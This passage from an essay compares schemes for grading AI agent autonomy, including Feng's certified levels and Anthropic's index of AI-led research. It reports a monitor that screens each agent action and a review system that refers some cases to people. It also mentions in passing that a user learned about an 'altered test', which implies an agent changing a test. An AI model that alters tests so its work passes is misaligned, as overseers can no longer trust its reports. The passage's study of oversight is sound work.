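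The user's role generally shrinks from level 1 to level 5, so the levels are in a reasonable order, but real agents can fall between them. A coding agent might ask for approval only before important actions, as at level 4, but let the user edit any file or take over at any time, as at level 2. The number of interruptions isn't a reliable guide to how much influence the user has, either. A user may have less influence over an agent that requests thirty routine approvals than over one that asks once about its plan.

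The scheme classifies an agent with particular tools in a particular environment. Feng and colleagues proposed that developers make the case for a level and that an outside body check it and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level of autonomy. The maximum could be useful to a regulator even if users often choose less autonomy. But a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, for example if the shop owner connects the agent to the payment system. Renewal could be quicker after a minor change, but a general assistant's users may make such changes every day.

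The proposed evaluation method conflicts with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. Evaluators first run the agent without help. If it reaches a set success rate on all the main tasks, it is at level 5; otherwise, they gradually involve the user more until it succeeds. An agent that completes 80% of each kind of task alone would be at level 5 if the required rate were 75%, but at a lower level if the rate were 90%, with no change to its design. The method therefore partly measures the agent's capability. A direct test of the design would check when the agent asks for help and what the user can stop or change.

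The names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, lists these levels beside others named after the AI's role. At "AI as a consultant", the AI does substantial work only when a person calls on it, whereas at "User as a consultant", the agent takes the initiative and asks the person for advice. "Collaborator" is level 3 in one scheme and level 2 in the other.

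Organisations may start to use such levels to manage agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels for agents that organisations build themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. Its summary says that the user at level 5 can only monitor, but this omits the emergency off-switch, which is the user's only remaining control in Feng's original.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

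Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* classifies work instead of systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this because it wanted to show the public how much of its AI research and development is done by AI.

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after an American database of jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far current AI automated each one. The six ratings, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5, are as follows:

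| Rating | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Is occasionally convenient, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

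According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. These figures are shares of the work at each level, so they don't depend on the levels being equally spaced.

The levels are in a plausible order, but what they measure changes along the scale. The lower levels describe how useful the AI is, and the higher ones also describe who directs and approves the work. An AI that completes a task from a general request, with nobody reviewing the result, does the amount of work described at level 4 with the supervision described at level 5.

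The top level is also open to interpretation. As Mint describes AL5, the AI would identify the problem itself, solve it and put the solution into use. Epoch AI's rubric does not mention identifying the problem, so an AI that carried out an assigned task alone might reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Anthropic's. The four-stage model also leaves out choosing a problem, because it starts with information about a situation.

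The label itself can cause confusion, because AL4 is the highest level in the software engineering scheme and the second highest in Anthropic's.

A task can look more or less automated depending on the size of the step being graded. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards and referred about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people. Nobody could approve a billion decisions individually, but a person might approve each finished piece of work. The task could then be at AL4 while most of the actions within it were at level 7 or above on the short list of ten levels.

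Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI had called its own ratings "quite subjective". Two copies of one model could agree perfectly and both make the same mistake. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

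The boundary between "close direction" and "a general request" is particularly important because so much of the work lies just below it. If a different reading of the boundary moved one-eighth of the AL3 work to AL4, the share that Claude "leads" would rise from 26% to about 34% without any change in what Claude or the staff did. A shift of that size could not explain the whole increase since February, but it could easily distort a comparison between two companies.

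Outside raters could check this. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other laboratories could produce the index from their own data and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to give embedded evaluators access to its data and have them monitor such measures.

Confidentiality may limit what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not who leads each task. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important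 contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, because the percentage does not measure how important that work is.

### A test using real sessions

Logs of real use could supply the evidence these schemes lack. For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, including how much autonomy users gave it. Feng's certificates would instead record how much autonomy developers allowed. But a single score for a whole conversation would miss changes within it, like those in the shop owner's five messages. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, so finding enough examples should not be difficult.

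A good test would randomly select one decision from each of 400 sessions, using a rule fixed beforehand. Trained raters who had not designed any of the schemes would see the whole session up to the final report. Each would independently record the stage, who did the work, who could approve or stop it, and what the user learned. Language models from at least two companies would rate the same decisions, to show whether a model rates its own maker's product more favorably.

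If two people agreed with a kappa of 0.8 over 400 decisions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.76 to 0.84. Agreement that high may be achievable, since Johnson and her fellow raters reached a kappa above 0.8, after calibration, when they sorted studies of adaptive automation by features such as who could change the allocation. But raters might agree less about conversations, which are much less orderly than the fixed designs described in published experiments.

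Raters might agree on descriptions that are not useful, so a second group could receive only the ratings and answer factual questions about each session, such as whether the user saw another option, could have stopped the edit, or learned about the altered test. Some would get the stage and level, others Feng's level, and others the rating from Anthropic's scale. If the stage and level produced more correct answers, the older taxonomies would be worth keeping for individual decisions. If raters could not agree on where a decision began, or if the answers were no better than with a single level, developers would do better to publish what an assistant may do without asking and what its user can see and undo.
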